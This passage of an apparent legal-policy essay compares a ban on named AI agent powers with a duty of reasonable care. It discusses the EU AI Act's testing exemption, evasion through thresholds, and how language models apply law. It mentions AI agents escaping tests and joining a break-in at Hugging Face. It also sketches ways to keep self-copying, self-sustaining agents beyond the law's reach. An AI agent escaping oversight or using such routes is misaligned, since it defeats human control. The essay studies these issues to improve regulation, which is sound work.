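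The Commission also has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 work on AI safety. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three nonprofits and supporters including Stuart Russell complain that the law's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about computing use and test results.

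### Does the law reach into the laboratory?

Both incidents happened during testing, and it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to testing. Article 2(8), as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

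Bot Mutiny reports that an anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different reading. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

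A company's internal use of a model might also count as putting it into service. Pistillo thinks this is the better reading of the Act, at least for use inside the EU. He would exempt only models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, such as a model trained with a known fault for researchers to study. A model that helps to develop the next commercial product would be covered. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act.

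This reading covers an AI lab's everyday use of its own coding agents but may not cover the July incident, because OpenAI was still testing the research model that was mainly responsible. Even Pistillo accepts that testing before any deployment, internal or external, is arguably exempt. The Commission would have a stronger case if OpenAI was already using the model for other work, or if a released model also took part in the attack.

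Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside the laboratory. OpenAI's test involved Hugging Face's real servers, but OpenAI had planned to keep it inside the laboratory, so the phrase probably does not cover it.

If the official's reading prevails, the Act will cover a dangerous test only after it has gone wrong. That is liability after the fact, with the weakness Shavell identified. A company with €20 billion in annual sales would face a fine of at most €600 million, however much damage its agent did. Article 93 has a similar gap, since the Commission can't recall a model that nobody has released. It would have to rely on its power to require mitigation measures, which it can use only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.

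The dispute has little to do with whether the law is a rule or a standard, since a drafter could write either kind to cover development. Clause B covers it, but Clause A doesn't.

### Having to convince a court first

The burden of proof, and who decides whether it has been met, can matter more than the wording of the duty. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

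Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the draft would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

There is a reasonable argument for involving a court. An order to withdraw a leading model could cost a company billions of dollars, and officials might issue one for political reasons or from a misunderstanding. A judge who hears both sides helps protect against such orders.

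The word "imminent" is harder to defend. Suppose government scientists conclude that a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the next three years. Almost anyone would call that risk intolerable, but it is hard to call it imminent. If the government must wait until the danger is days away, it has only those days to notice the danger, assemble the evidence and persuade a judge. Even OpenAI, with far better access than any official would have, was slow to notice what its agents were doing.

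Other proposals put the burden of proof on the company, either before release, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, or after an official order, as in the AI Kill Switch Act. The EU's system resembles the Kill Switch Act because the Commission can request measures without a court's permission. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the model stays off the market under licensing but stays on it under Anthropic's draft, with either Clause A or Clause B.

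### Measuring self-improvement

Prosecutors under either clause need measurements that mostly don't exist yet. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, is meant to create some, though it forbids nothing. According to Whitesides's office, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems develop their successors without human help. Tests before a model's release would have to measure this ability directly.

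Federal evaluators could also request a company's internal figures, including estimates of how much work its AI does without human review, and the methods behind those estimates. The methods matter a lot because companies can reach the same figure by measuring different things. If one company reports that AI does 80% of its research because AI writes 80% of its code, and another reports the same figure because AI chooses 80% of its experiments, the second has handed over much more control.

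A ban on recursive self-improvement needs such figures to show where ordinary automation ends and the forbidden activity begins. A court applying a duty could also use them. For example, if a company's AI did five times as much unreviewed work as its competitors' AI, the company would need to explain why.

The bill's main weakness is that the evaluators get their authority from testing agreements between government and industry. Whitesides describes the bill as applying "when frontier labs partner with federal evaluators", so a company that declined to take part could apparently keep its figures to itself. The same release describes Washington as "essentially flying blind", but a voluntary scheme would give the government information mainly about the companies that agreed to take part.

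### Planting breaches

Researchers could measure most of this by planting breaches and having inspectors look for them. They might set up 60 deployments of AI agents on isolated machines. In 20, an agent would have a power that Clause A forbids. Another 20 would have careless operators, with off switches that don't work or alerts that nobody reads. The last 20 would be sound. One team of inspectors would look for breaches of Clause A and another for breaches of Clause B. Each team would have a month and the kind of access that Article 92 allows. Retired judges would then decide which cases the teams had proved.

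The results would show how many breaches each team missed, how many compliant deployments it wrongly flagged, and how much it spent. If the Clause A team proved 16 of its 20 breaches and the Clause B team only 8, supporters of a ban would have strong evidence that their law is easier to enforce. The researchers should then repeat the exercise without access to the companies' systems. If both teams then found almost nothing, legislators would do better to focus on inspection powers than on choosing between the clauses.

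Tracing needs a separate test, because these inspectors would already know whose agents they were examining. With the hosting companies' consent, researchers could run harmless agents on servers rented through several intermediaries and measure how long investigators took to find who started the agents.

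## How each form can be evaded

A developer can legally keep a dangerous agent by changing it until the wording of the law no longer covers it. Such a change is evasion only if people are no better able to stop the agent than before. A company that removes an agent's power to copy itself and has an engineer decide whether to start each copy is complying with Clause A (the ban on named powers) rather than evading it.

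### When rare cases become common

David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, explained in a 1999 article on tax law why precise rules encourage avoidance. Working out how to treat a rare transaction takes about as much effort as working out how to treat a common one, and does much less good, so drafters sensibly let a rule give the wrong answer in some rare cases. But once the rule is public, anyone who would gain from a wrong answer has a reason to turn an ordinary transaction into one of the rare ones. The rare cases then become common, and a gap that seemed too small to close can let through most of what the drafters wanted to stop.

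Suppose a tax of $100 applies to 99% of deals and misses 1% because of an odd feature in their contracts. If adding that feature costs $500, the tax will keep missing about 1%. If a lawyer can add it for $20, the tax may soon miss nearly every deal. The drafters can add a rule for that feature, but the law gets longer and the new rule has its own gaps. Under a standard, a court can look at the rearranged deal and decide that nothing important has changed.

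The argument depends on how easily people can change the form of what they do while keeping the substance. Speed limits are hard to avoid this way because a driver going 80 mph cannot make it count as a different speed. Leases are easier to rearrange. For decades, American accounting rules made a company record leased equipment as an asset, with a matching debt, if the lease covered at least 75% of the equipment's useful life. A company that wanted the equipment without the debt could sign a lease for 74%. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, cite research from 1988 on companies that had relied heavily on leases that the rule would put on the balance sheet. After the rule appeared, those companies moved towards leases that they could keep off it.

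Software is also easy to redesign. The earlier example of 1,000 agents assumed that a list of powers would flag 6 of the 10 dangerous ones and that no operator would redesign an agent in response. If the operators of three of those six changed their agents to fall outside the list, the list would flag only three of the dangerous agents. Operators of harmless agents would redesign theirs too, which would cost them money but wouldn't endanger anyone.

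### The chip thresholds

American export controls show how this happens in AI law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send certain advanced chips to China. Its main definition covered a chip only if it passed two thresholds:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- It had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.

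A chip that fell below either threshold was outside the definition. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power as the chip it replaced but slower connections.

The slower connections made the chips less useful for training large models, which developers train on many chips linked together. But the Bureau decided that the reduction was too small. It explained that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily.

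The Bureau changed the measure in October 2023. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, it dropped connection speed from the criteria and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old processing threshold or a new one for performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the changes also targeted buyers who might combine many smaller chips to match the power of one restricted chip. One of the several tiers in the new limits covers chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800 if their density is at least 1.6.

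The 2022 rule could be evaded partly because it joined two numerical thresholds with "and", so a seller could escape it by lowering whichever number mattered less to its customers. Clause A joins its three powers with "or", so a developer has to avoid all three. This makes the clause harder to evade, though it doesn't help if each power has an easy substitute.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the 2023 limits. The Bureau issued further rules in January 2025, and the next month its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry for these chips again.

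### Routes around a ban on named powers

Someone trying to evade Clause A would look for a way to get the benefit of a forbidden power without the agent itself exercising it. A person, another company, or a service that the clause does not mention could take the forbidden step instead.

Human approval of copying can become a formality, as it can for code changes. An employee who approves a request every 30 seconds can approve 960 in an eight-hour day, so paying one employee is enough to make a great deal of copying permissible under Clause A. Clause B (the duty of reasonable care) would still apply, because a court could find that an approver who understands none of the requests does not provide effective human control.

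If a second company starts the copies or holds the money, the first company can argue that its agent merely placed an order. Clause B covers anyone who develops or deploys an agent, so both companies may owe a duty. Each could still take reasonable-looking precautions over its own part while nobody watches the whole. If the second company is abroad, a court may be able to reach only the first, and would have to decide whether that company should have foreseen what its supplier would do.

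Clause B most easily handles services that the text does not name. Suppose a deployer pays for a year of computing in advance, with automatic restarts whenever a machine fails. Clause A probably doesn't apply, because the agent isn't paying for its own operation and the hosting company's software does the restarting. But if the deployer then loses the means to cancel, the agent may run for months without anyone in charge. Under Clause B, it doesn't matter which service kept the agent running.

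Clause B therefore covers most of these arrangements, provided that somebody notices them and a judge recognizes them as evasion. Tax, money-laundering and firearms law all have doctrines against similar arrangements, and a legislature could adapt those doctrines for Clause A. General words at the end of the list would also cover some of these arrangements.

### Looking careful

A company cannot easily do the bare minimum to meet a standard like "reasonable care", because it doesn't know exactly what the standard requires. It can instead try to influence the people who will decide whether it has met the standard.

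Paperwork is one way to evade a standard. Under SB 1047, courts would have considered the quality of a developer's written safety protocol, which a developer can improve by hiring better writers. If $1 million of documents lowers the chance of liability as much as $10 million of monitoring, a company that cares only about profit will buy the documents. Courts can limit this by asking for evidence that the precautions work, such as the results of unannounced shutdown tests.

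A company can also shop for experts. Suppose an honest expert has a 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe design. If the company consults five experts who judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The company can then show the court only a favorable report without anyone lying, since the expert who testifies may sincerely believe the design is safe. A law could require companies to disclose every opinion they commission, or let the regulator choose the expert.

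Where the law relies on a company's own safety plan, the company can rewrite the plan. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any adjustment publicly and would first check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. There is a case for the change, since one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But the provision weakens the plan under intense competition, when the public most needs its protection.

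SB 53 allows developers to change their safety plans. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new plan and a justification within 30 days, and from then on it has to follow only the new plan. Under Clause B, the old plan would still be useful evidence, because a court could ask why the developer had dropped a precaution it once thought necessary.

### Exploiting what only the company knows

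Companies usually know better than regulators what a precaution would cost them. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, show how a large company can use this advantage to weaken a standard. (Weisbach is the author of the tax argument above.) In their model, each company either takes a precaution or does not. The precaution is worth σ to everyone else, and it costs the company either a low amount, c_L, or a high amount, c_H:

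> 0 < c_L < σ < c_H

The regulator wants only low-cost companies to take the precaution, but it can't tell which companies those are. Suppose the benefit is 10, the low cost is 6 and the high cost is 14. A regulator that writes a rule has to decide in advance whether to require the precaution. If p is the chance that a company's cost is low, requiring it is worthwhile on average when 6p + 14(1 − p) < 10, or p > 1/2.

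Under a standard, the regulator watches what companies do before it settles the requirement. This works fairly well when there are many small companies, because no single company can affect the outcome much and the regulator learns about costs from all of them.

A single large company has a reason not to take a precaution early. Suppose the precaution has a benefit of 10 and would cost the company 6 at the start but 11 if added later. If the company does nothing, a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not order the precaution later, because it would then cost more than it is worth. The company saves 6, and society loses the net gain of 4 that a rule would have secured. If adding the precaution later cost only 8 in total, the regulator could credibly threaten to order it, at least if it was fairly sure that the company's costs were low.

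Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and changing a model or its infrastructure after training can be expensive. The EU's Code of Practice often ties its requirements to the state of the art, which gives these companies a further reason to hold back because they largely determine it. Under the analytical model, standards therefore suit the many small deployers and rules suit the few large developers. Schuett and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite because large companies cope better with legal uncertainty. Both considerations matter, but a regulator that uses principles for frontier developers should expect some of them to do less than they could.

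The tactic fails if the harm is large enough. If the precaution were worth 1,000, the regulator would order it whether it cost 6 or 11. The tactic works best for precautions of moderate value, or when the company can persuade the regulator that the danger is moderate.

The model cannot show whether rules or standards are easier to evade overall, because Kotowski and colleagues assume that the government enforces rules perfectly. This assumption leaves out the kind of avoidance that Weisbach described in 1999.

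### What finance officers do

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) describes two experiments that tested whether people behave better under precise or imprecise wording. Chief financial officers decided how to report a lease, some under a precise test, like the 75% threshold, and others under a vaguer one. Those under the vaguer test were less likely to report "aggressively" by keeping the lease off the balance sheet, which made the company look healthier. They also agreed with each other more. A strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts, made officers less aggressive under the precise test but had no effect under the vaguer one.

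Lim and Cheng (2016) report in *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* that the nearly 100 American executives surveyed feared second-guessing and the costs of regulation and lawsuits. Under a numerical limit, an officer who keeps a lease covering 74% of the equipment's life off the books can point to the number, but if the test is whether the lease covers the "major part" of that life, the officer has to defend a judgment.

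Hunter and colleagues partly repeated the experiment with 135 experienced preparers of financial statements, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh. Each played the controller of a fictional company that was just short of its earnings forecast. The lease lasted seven years, with an option for an eighth, so even the precise test required participants to judge whether the eighth year counted. They rated their decision from 1 (definitely keep the lease off the balance sheet) to 10 (definitely record it).

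The researchers also varied how the company paid its managers. Some participants read that managers received shares they could sell at any time, and others that managers had to hold their shares for at least five years. The average ratings, which Hunter presented in a set of slides, were:

| Wording of the test | Managers can sell shares at any time | Managers must hold shares for five years |
|---|---|---|
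| Precise (75% of useful life) | 5.60 | 6.39 |
| Imprecise ("major part" of useful life) | 6.93 | 5.09 |

People with short-term incentives were more cautious under the imprecise wording, as in the original study, while those with long-term incentives were more cautious under the precise wording. The evidence that incentives changed the effect of the wording is fairly good (p = 0.026). The evidence for either direction alone is weaker, because each group had only 32 to 35 people and their answers varied so much that the gap between the two wordings is less than twice its standard error under both kinds of incentive. Hunter and colleagues found no sign that fear of second-guessing by regulators explained the results, although concern about the lease's economic substance explained part of them.

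Evidence from real companies is mixed. Lim and Cheng describe a study of large companies' lease accounts from 2007 to 2009, which found more aggressive reporting under precise American rules than under vaguer international ones. But *The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) found that removing numerical thresholds did not materially change how retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US reported leases. Accounting Today's *Earnings Management Just as Bad under IFRS as U.S. GAAP* describes a separate study of 616 financial officers, which found that managing earnings was pervasive under both American and international rules.

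Finance officers may also overestimate the danger of vague wording. Lim and Cheng describe an experiment in which most mock juries found against an auditor who had allowed aggressive reporting under a precise standard, but most found in the auditor's favour when the standard was imprecise. If companies learned that juries were this forgiving, vague wording might deter them less.

The experiments apply only partly to AI agents. A developer racing to release a product is in much the same position as a manager who wants a good quarter, so Clause B might make it more careful than Clause A would. But outside auditors check public companies' accounts every year, and a lease is a contract that anyone can reread later. No comparable profession checks AI agents, and evidence about how an agent behaved may disappear when the company updates it. Without someone who can credibly challenge its judgment,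 an AI developer has less reason than a finance officer to fear a vague standard. The experiments also didn't let participants redesign the lease, which in practice is the main way to avoid the 75% threshold.

### Repairing the law

It is often easy to see when someone evades a rule. The 2022 chip rule measured performance by the highest figures in the manufacturer's manuals or brochures, so officials could learn from Nvidia's marketing that a chip fell outside the limits, and they then knew roughly what to change in the rule.

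The revised definition came into force on November 17, 2023, almost thirteen months after the original took effect on October 21, 2022. Sales made in between were legal, and a new rule could not recover the chips already sold. AI agents change quickly enough for such a delay to matter, as the replication tests by Air and colleagues showed.

Repairs also make a rule longer, and after enough of them it can lose much of the clarity that was the reason for choosing a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answers 43 public comments on 78 topics and adds new entries to nine categories of goods. Including its explanations, it fills 60 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 version, and that other companies would either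 break it unknowingly or restrict legitimate trade to be safe. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations.

Evasion of rules is harder to spot when a company runs agents for its own use, because it doesn't have to advertise them as it would a chip it sells. The employee who approves 960 requests a day leaves a log showing human approval for every copy, so an inspector would have to look at the timestamps to suspect anything.

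A company may evade a standard without leaving a trace, because a weak safety plan that a regulator has accepted looks much like a strong one. Galle and Shay (2023) describe a similar problem in American tax administration. The public cannot see when the tax agencies decide not to pursue a taxpayer, and nobody can effectively challenge in court a decision that costs the government money. An AI regulator that was too easily satisfied could escape scrutiny in the same way. Galle and Shay's point also applies to weak enforcement of rules, but an outsider can at least compare a company's conduct with a published rule.

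Evasion of a standard is easier to correct once somebody notices it. A court can hold that a company's paperwork never amounted to reasonable care and penalise the company without waiting for new wording. Suppose officials take three months to spot a gap in a rule and another twelve to close it. The evasion lasts fifteen months, and the company keeps what it gained. If a standard applies instead, and each year there is a 20% chance that somebody sees through the company's paperwork, the evasion lasts five years on average, but the company may then have to pay for all of it. The rule is better if the main aim is to stop the conduct soon, but the prospect of a large penalty under the standard may be more useful if it deters companies from trying. It will do little to deter a company that expects to be bankrupt by then, or rich enough to pay easily.

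### Paying people to find the gaps

Before passing either clause, legislators could test both by hiring people to evade them. One group of lawyers and engineers would design, on paper only, agents that complied with Clause A but that nobody could reliably stop. The drafters would close each gap, and the group would try again. If the cheapest successful design cost $10,000 in the first round and $5 million by the fifth, the repairs would be working. If it still cost $10,000, Weisbach's argument would fully apply, and any list of this kind would soon be evaded. The group should keep its designs confidential, since some would help people who wanted to build such agents.

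For Clause B, another group would prepare the legal defence of a careless deployment. Half of a panel of retired judges would see only the facts, and the other half would also see a long safety plan and a favourable expert report. If 80% of the first half found a breach but only 40% of the second half did, the paperwork alone would have halved the chance of liability.

The plan changes that companies publish under SB 53 will also provide evidence. Researchers could record whether each change tightened or loosened the plan, and how soon afterwards the company released a model that the old plan would have held back.

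## When the content of the law is settled, and by whom

Closing a gap in a rule costs money, because officials have to study the problem, draft new wording and answer objections. A vague duty needs fewer amendments, but every company it covers has to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what it requires. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when lawmakers settle their content, and compares them partly on these costs. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to use, both for companies deciding what to do and for courts judging what they did.

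Lawmakers write a rule once, so it is better value when more people use it. Kaplow gives the example of dry cleaners, who all have to dispose of similar chemicals. A small shop could not easily study how its waste affects the water supply, and if every shop tried, they would all pay for the same research. It is cheaper for the government to do one study and publish a rule. If almost nobody uses a chemical, the study may not be worth doing, since the question of how to dispose of it may never come up.

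The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often people use a law. A clear rule about customer-service agents that start extra copies of themselves might guide thousands of companies without a single case reaching court. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are rare, and the next one will probably happen differently, so a rule that fits only that incident might never apply again.

### Ten developers and a thousand deployers

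A simplified version of the comparison is:

> total cost = cost of writing + (number of users × yearly cost per user × years)

Suppose a rule about AI agents costs $20 million to write and each company spends $0.5 million a year applying it, while a standard costs $2 million to write and each company spends $2 million a year applying it. These numbers are invented. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars.

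| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 frontier developers, one year | 25 | 22 |
| 10 frontier developers, two years | 30 | 42 |
| The same, if the legislature rewrites the rule in the second year | 50 | 42 |
| 1,000 deployers, one year | 520 | 2,002 |
| 1,000 deployers, two years, with the same rewriting | 1,040 | 4,002 |

With 10 developers, the rule costs $18 million more to write than the standard but saves them $15 million a year, so the savings cover the extra cost after 1.2 years. If the legislature has to rewrite the rule every year, they never do. With 1,000 deployers, the rule saves $1.5 billion a year and covers its extra cost in less than a week, so it is cheaper than the standard in the first year even with annual rewriting. The right form may therefore be different for a few developers than for many deployers.

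A small deployer, such as a bakery, will not spend $2 million a year working out what "reasonable care" means. Suppose it spends $2,000 a year on the standard and would spend $500 a year on the rule. With 1,000 such deployers, the rule takes 12 years to pay for itself. With 100,000, it takes about six weeks. The case for writing rules for small deployers therefore depends on a great many of them using similar agents.

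The formula also leaves out how people behave, which Kaplow includes in the full comparison. Companies can learn what a rule requires more cheaply and accurately than what a standard requires, so they are more likely to comply. This can easily matter more than legal costs. If a clear rule cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an average of $100 million a year, four times the rule's full yearly cost for the 10 developers, including annual rewriting. A badly chosen rule could do just as much harm by steering developers towards the wrong precautions.

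Kaplow thinks rules can be worth writing even when they are expected to change. Expected change makes rules less valuable, but people still benefit from guidance in the meantime, and tax codes are detailed even though they are often revised. A standard can change too, with less warning, when judges start to apply it differently.

Each revision also raises the question of how to treat agents already in use. Legislators often exempt existing products from a new law. Kaplow argues that this encourages people to invest too much in things the government may later ban. A developer who expected an exemption would have a reason to release a risky agent before the new rule took effect. When the government learns that a product was dangerous all along, Kaplow would also make companies liable for past harm, to give them a reason to look for dangers early. In the United States, this liability could only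 be civil, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

### Does the legislature know enough to choose?

In his 1997 essay *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, the law professor Eric Posner applies Kaplow's comparison to an activity that may or may not prove harmful. In the simplest case, nobody looks up the law before acting, so whether it is a rule or a standard does not affect what people do. The legislature then compares the cost of writing a rule with the cost of a court case multiplied by the number of accidents it expects. If the rule costs $20 million and each case costs $3 million, a standard is cheaper unless there are at least seven cases.

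The comparison becomes much harder once people take legal advice, because the legislature must estimate what the advice costs, how many people would pay for it under each form of law, and how much more careful it would make them. Posner objects that a legislature that knew all this would know enough to write the rule, and would have no reason to make a court repeat the research. If it tried to save money by researching only which form to use, it would first have to decide whether that research was worth doing, and so on without end. Posner observes that, in practice, legislatures mostly copy earlier laws.

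Posner's objection is overstated for ordinary deployers. A legislature can find out roughly how many companies use agents without knowing how to stop an agent from escaping. With 1,000 deployers in the earlier example, the rule would still be cheaper even if it saved them only a tenth of the estimate. The objection is more persuasive for frontier developers. With annual rewriting, the rule becomes cheaper at 14 companies, and a legislature that can only guess at the costs has little basis for deciding whether 10 is too few.

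Posner also worries that vague laws make people conform too much. He borrows an example from fellow law professor Lawrence Lessig. In the Soviet Union, the only motorcycle helmets available came from the West, and officials treated wearing one as disloyal. No law banned helmets, but by the early 1960s riders wore them only at night. Posner expects people under a standard to do whatever they think will look good to the authorities, and people under a rule to follow its letter, sometimes in ways that defeat its purpose.

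American courts are much less threatening than the Communist Party, and Posner calls the essay's points speculative. But a developer under Clause B (the duty of reasonable care) might well add approval buttons to every agent because judges would expect to see them, even where nobody reads what they are approving. The developer would then put too much effort into visible precautions and possibly too little into useful ones.

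### Who fills in the words

Someone eventually has to decide what "effective human control" means. If the legislature leaves it to the courts, the meaning stays unsettled until a suitable case arrives. Kaplow asks why lawmakers should wait for a precedent to turn part of a standard into a rule. By then a court has done much of the work of writing a rule, but people have had no rule to guide them in the meantime. Waiting makes sense if lawmakers are learning something, but they learn about only one set of facts from a single case. Commissioning a study would often be quicker.

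An agency can do such studies and revise its conclusions. For forty years, American courts gave agencies a lot of room to do this. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a federal statute means. An agency's view may still persuade them, but a statute's ambiguity is no longer a reason to defer to it.

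Suppose Congress passed Clause B as it stands, and an agency announced that effective human control meant being able to halt an AI agent within sixty seconds. A judge who thought the statute required less could reject the agency's reading. But *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to delegate such decisions explicitly. If the clause said "effective human control, as the agency defines it by regulation", the judge would mainly ask whether the agency had stayed within its authority and given good reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act takes this approach by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to set the details.

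Open delegation also makes the law easier to update. Under *Chevron*, an agency could change its reading of an ambiguous statute, and sometimes replace a court's reading with its own. Now, once a court has decided what the statute means, the agency must generally follow that reading unless a higher court or Congress changes it. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with general principles and moving to more specific rules, an approach that therefore needs a statute clearly giving an agency the power to write those rules. Very broad grants are also risky, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency a decision of great economic and political importance.

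Companies can supply the content fastest and know the most about their agents, but they would also be deciding how strict to be with themselves, as they do under SB 53. A legislature can write the content itself and answer to voters for it. Posner suggests that legislators often avoid this by leaving controversial subjects to standards, so that courts take the blame. Recent American AI bills do not fit this pattern well. The Sanders-Casar bill is among the most controversial and comes closest to a list of forbidden powers, while California and New York dropped their open-ended duties.

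### Instructions from a machine

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. A legislature would state a goal, such as fewer road deaths without too much delay. Machines would predict how different actions affected that goal and use the predictions to translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives. A driver approaching a bend in fog would receive a speed limit for that car on that bend in that weather. The limit would be as closely fitted to the circumstances as a standard, but the driver would know it in time to slow down.

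A micro-directive is still a rule by Kaplow's definition, because its content is settled before the driver acts. Only the cost of writing millions of them changes. A similar system for AI agents might process license requests at any hour. Before an agent started a copy of itself, its deployer's software would send a description of the agent, the machine and the off switch to a government system, which would approve or refuse the copy.

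Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts instead that computers will lead to "computable standards and dynamic rules". If software can predict how a court will apply a vague duty, companies have less need for a rule. In the earlier example, suppose AI legal advice cuts the yearly cost of using the standard from $2 million to $0.6 million per company. The rule then saves 10 developers a total of only $1 million a year, so it takes 18 years to pay for itself instead of 1.2.

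AI could also make rules cheaper to write. If it cut that cost from $20 million to $5 million and changed nothing else, the rule would be cheaper for the 10 developers even if the legislature rewrote it every year. So cheaper legal work could favour either rules or standards, depending on whether AI is better at drafting rules or at predicting judges' decisions.

A predictive system also needs past cases to learn from. Traffic engineers have records of millions of crashes, but METR's catalogue of agents acting against their users' intentions has 44 entries, and no court has applied anything like Clause B to an agent. With so few cases, the system's predictions about the escapes that legislators fear most would mostly be guesses. Somebody would also have to specify how much useful work to give up for a given reduction in risk. Legislators often choose vague words because they cannot agree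 on that, and the system cannot settle the disagreement for them.

A developer could also misuse such a system by submitting thousands of slightly different designs until one passed. Courts are too slow and expensive for anyone to search for gaps this way.

### How language models apply the law

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested whether an AI model would apply rules more faithfully than standards. It reused an experiment in which the law professors Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann asked 61 American federal judges to decide an invented case. A woman was seriously injured in a car her friend was driving, and her pain and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped compensation for these losses at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

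Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, under a rule that required them to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, under a standard that required them to choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both the driver and the victim lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the driver or the victim was more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on OpenAI's GPT-5.

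GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. The judges did so 52% of the time. They did better with the rule, averaging about 77% across its four versions, compared with 45% for the standard. The evidence for that difference is fairly weak because there were so few judges.

The experiment does not show that GPT-5 can apply every standard. It counted only one answer as correct under South Dakota's standard, so the model could succeed by treating the standard as a second rule. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard required that answer every time. The two states' laws differed in content as well as form, so it is hard to tell why the judges treated them differently.

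The judges may also have been trying to reach a fair result. Only 31% of them applied the Kansas limit, although it was the correct answer for 46%. Many judges dislike such limits because they leave badly injured people without full compensation, and a standard gives a judge more room to avoid them. Whether avoiding the limit counts as an error depends on what one thinks a standard is for. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with a similar contrast between GPT-4o, which followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic a defendant was, and professional judges, who were influenced by sympathy.

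Models agree much less when nobody has settled what the words mean. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They asked five open-weight models whether a chatbot's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

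One of the five most disputed principles required a reply to "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control". This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI could apply Clause B consistently, but the conversations were ordinary ones, and most probably had nothing to do with human control. The models may have differed on whether a reply about a recipe, for example, must express a preference for human control at all, or on what "flexibility" means. They were also smaller and older than the best current models.

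He and colleagues found that instructions on how to interpret a principle, such as reading it narrowly, generally reduced disagreement. Rewording the principle also helped. To test rewording, they had a single model judge 5,000 conversations using 12 methods of interpretation, and scored disagreement from 0 (all methods gave the same verdict) to 1 (an even split). For a principle on privacy and other rights, the score fell from 0.345 to 0.096 when the wording changed from "must respect" these rights to "must not infringe upon" them.

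That rewording also makes the principle easier to satisfy. A recipe does nothing to respect anyone's privacy, but it does not infringe it either, so the different methods of interpretation will tend to agree that the recipe complies. Seven people checked the rewordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions He and colleagues selected. In an AI law, the change could be substantial. If a drafter replaced "take reasonable care to prevent loss of control" with "do not cause loss of control", models would probably agree about more cases, but a company that had taken no precautions would comply until it caused a loss of control.

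The two sets of results are compatible, because GPT-5 was consistent when the legal materials pointed to one answer, and the open-weight models were inconsistent when the words left the answer open. Posner and Saran also cite a study in which some older models gave different answers to the same legal question up to half the time. Newer models are probably more consistent, but even a perfectly consistent model can apply a standard in a way that no legislature wanted.

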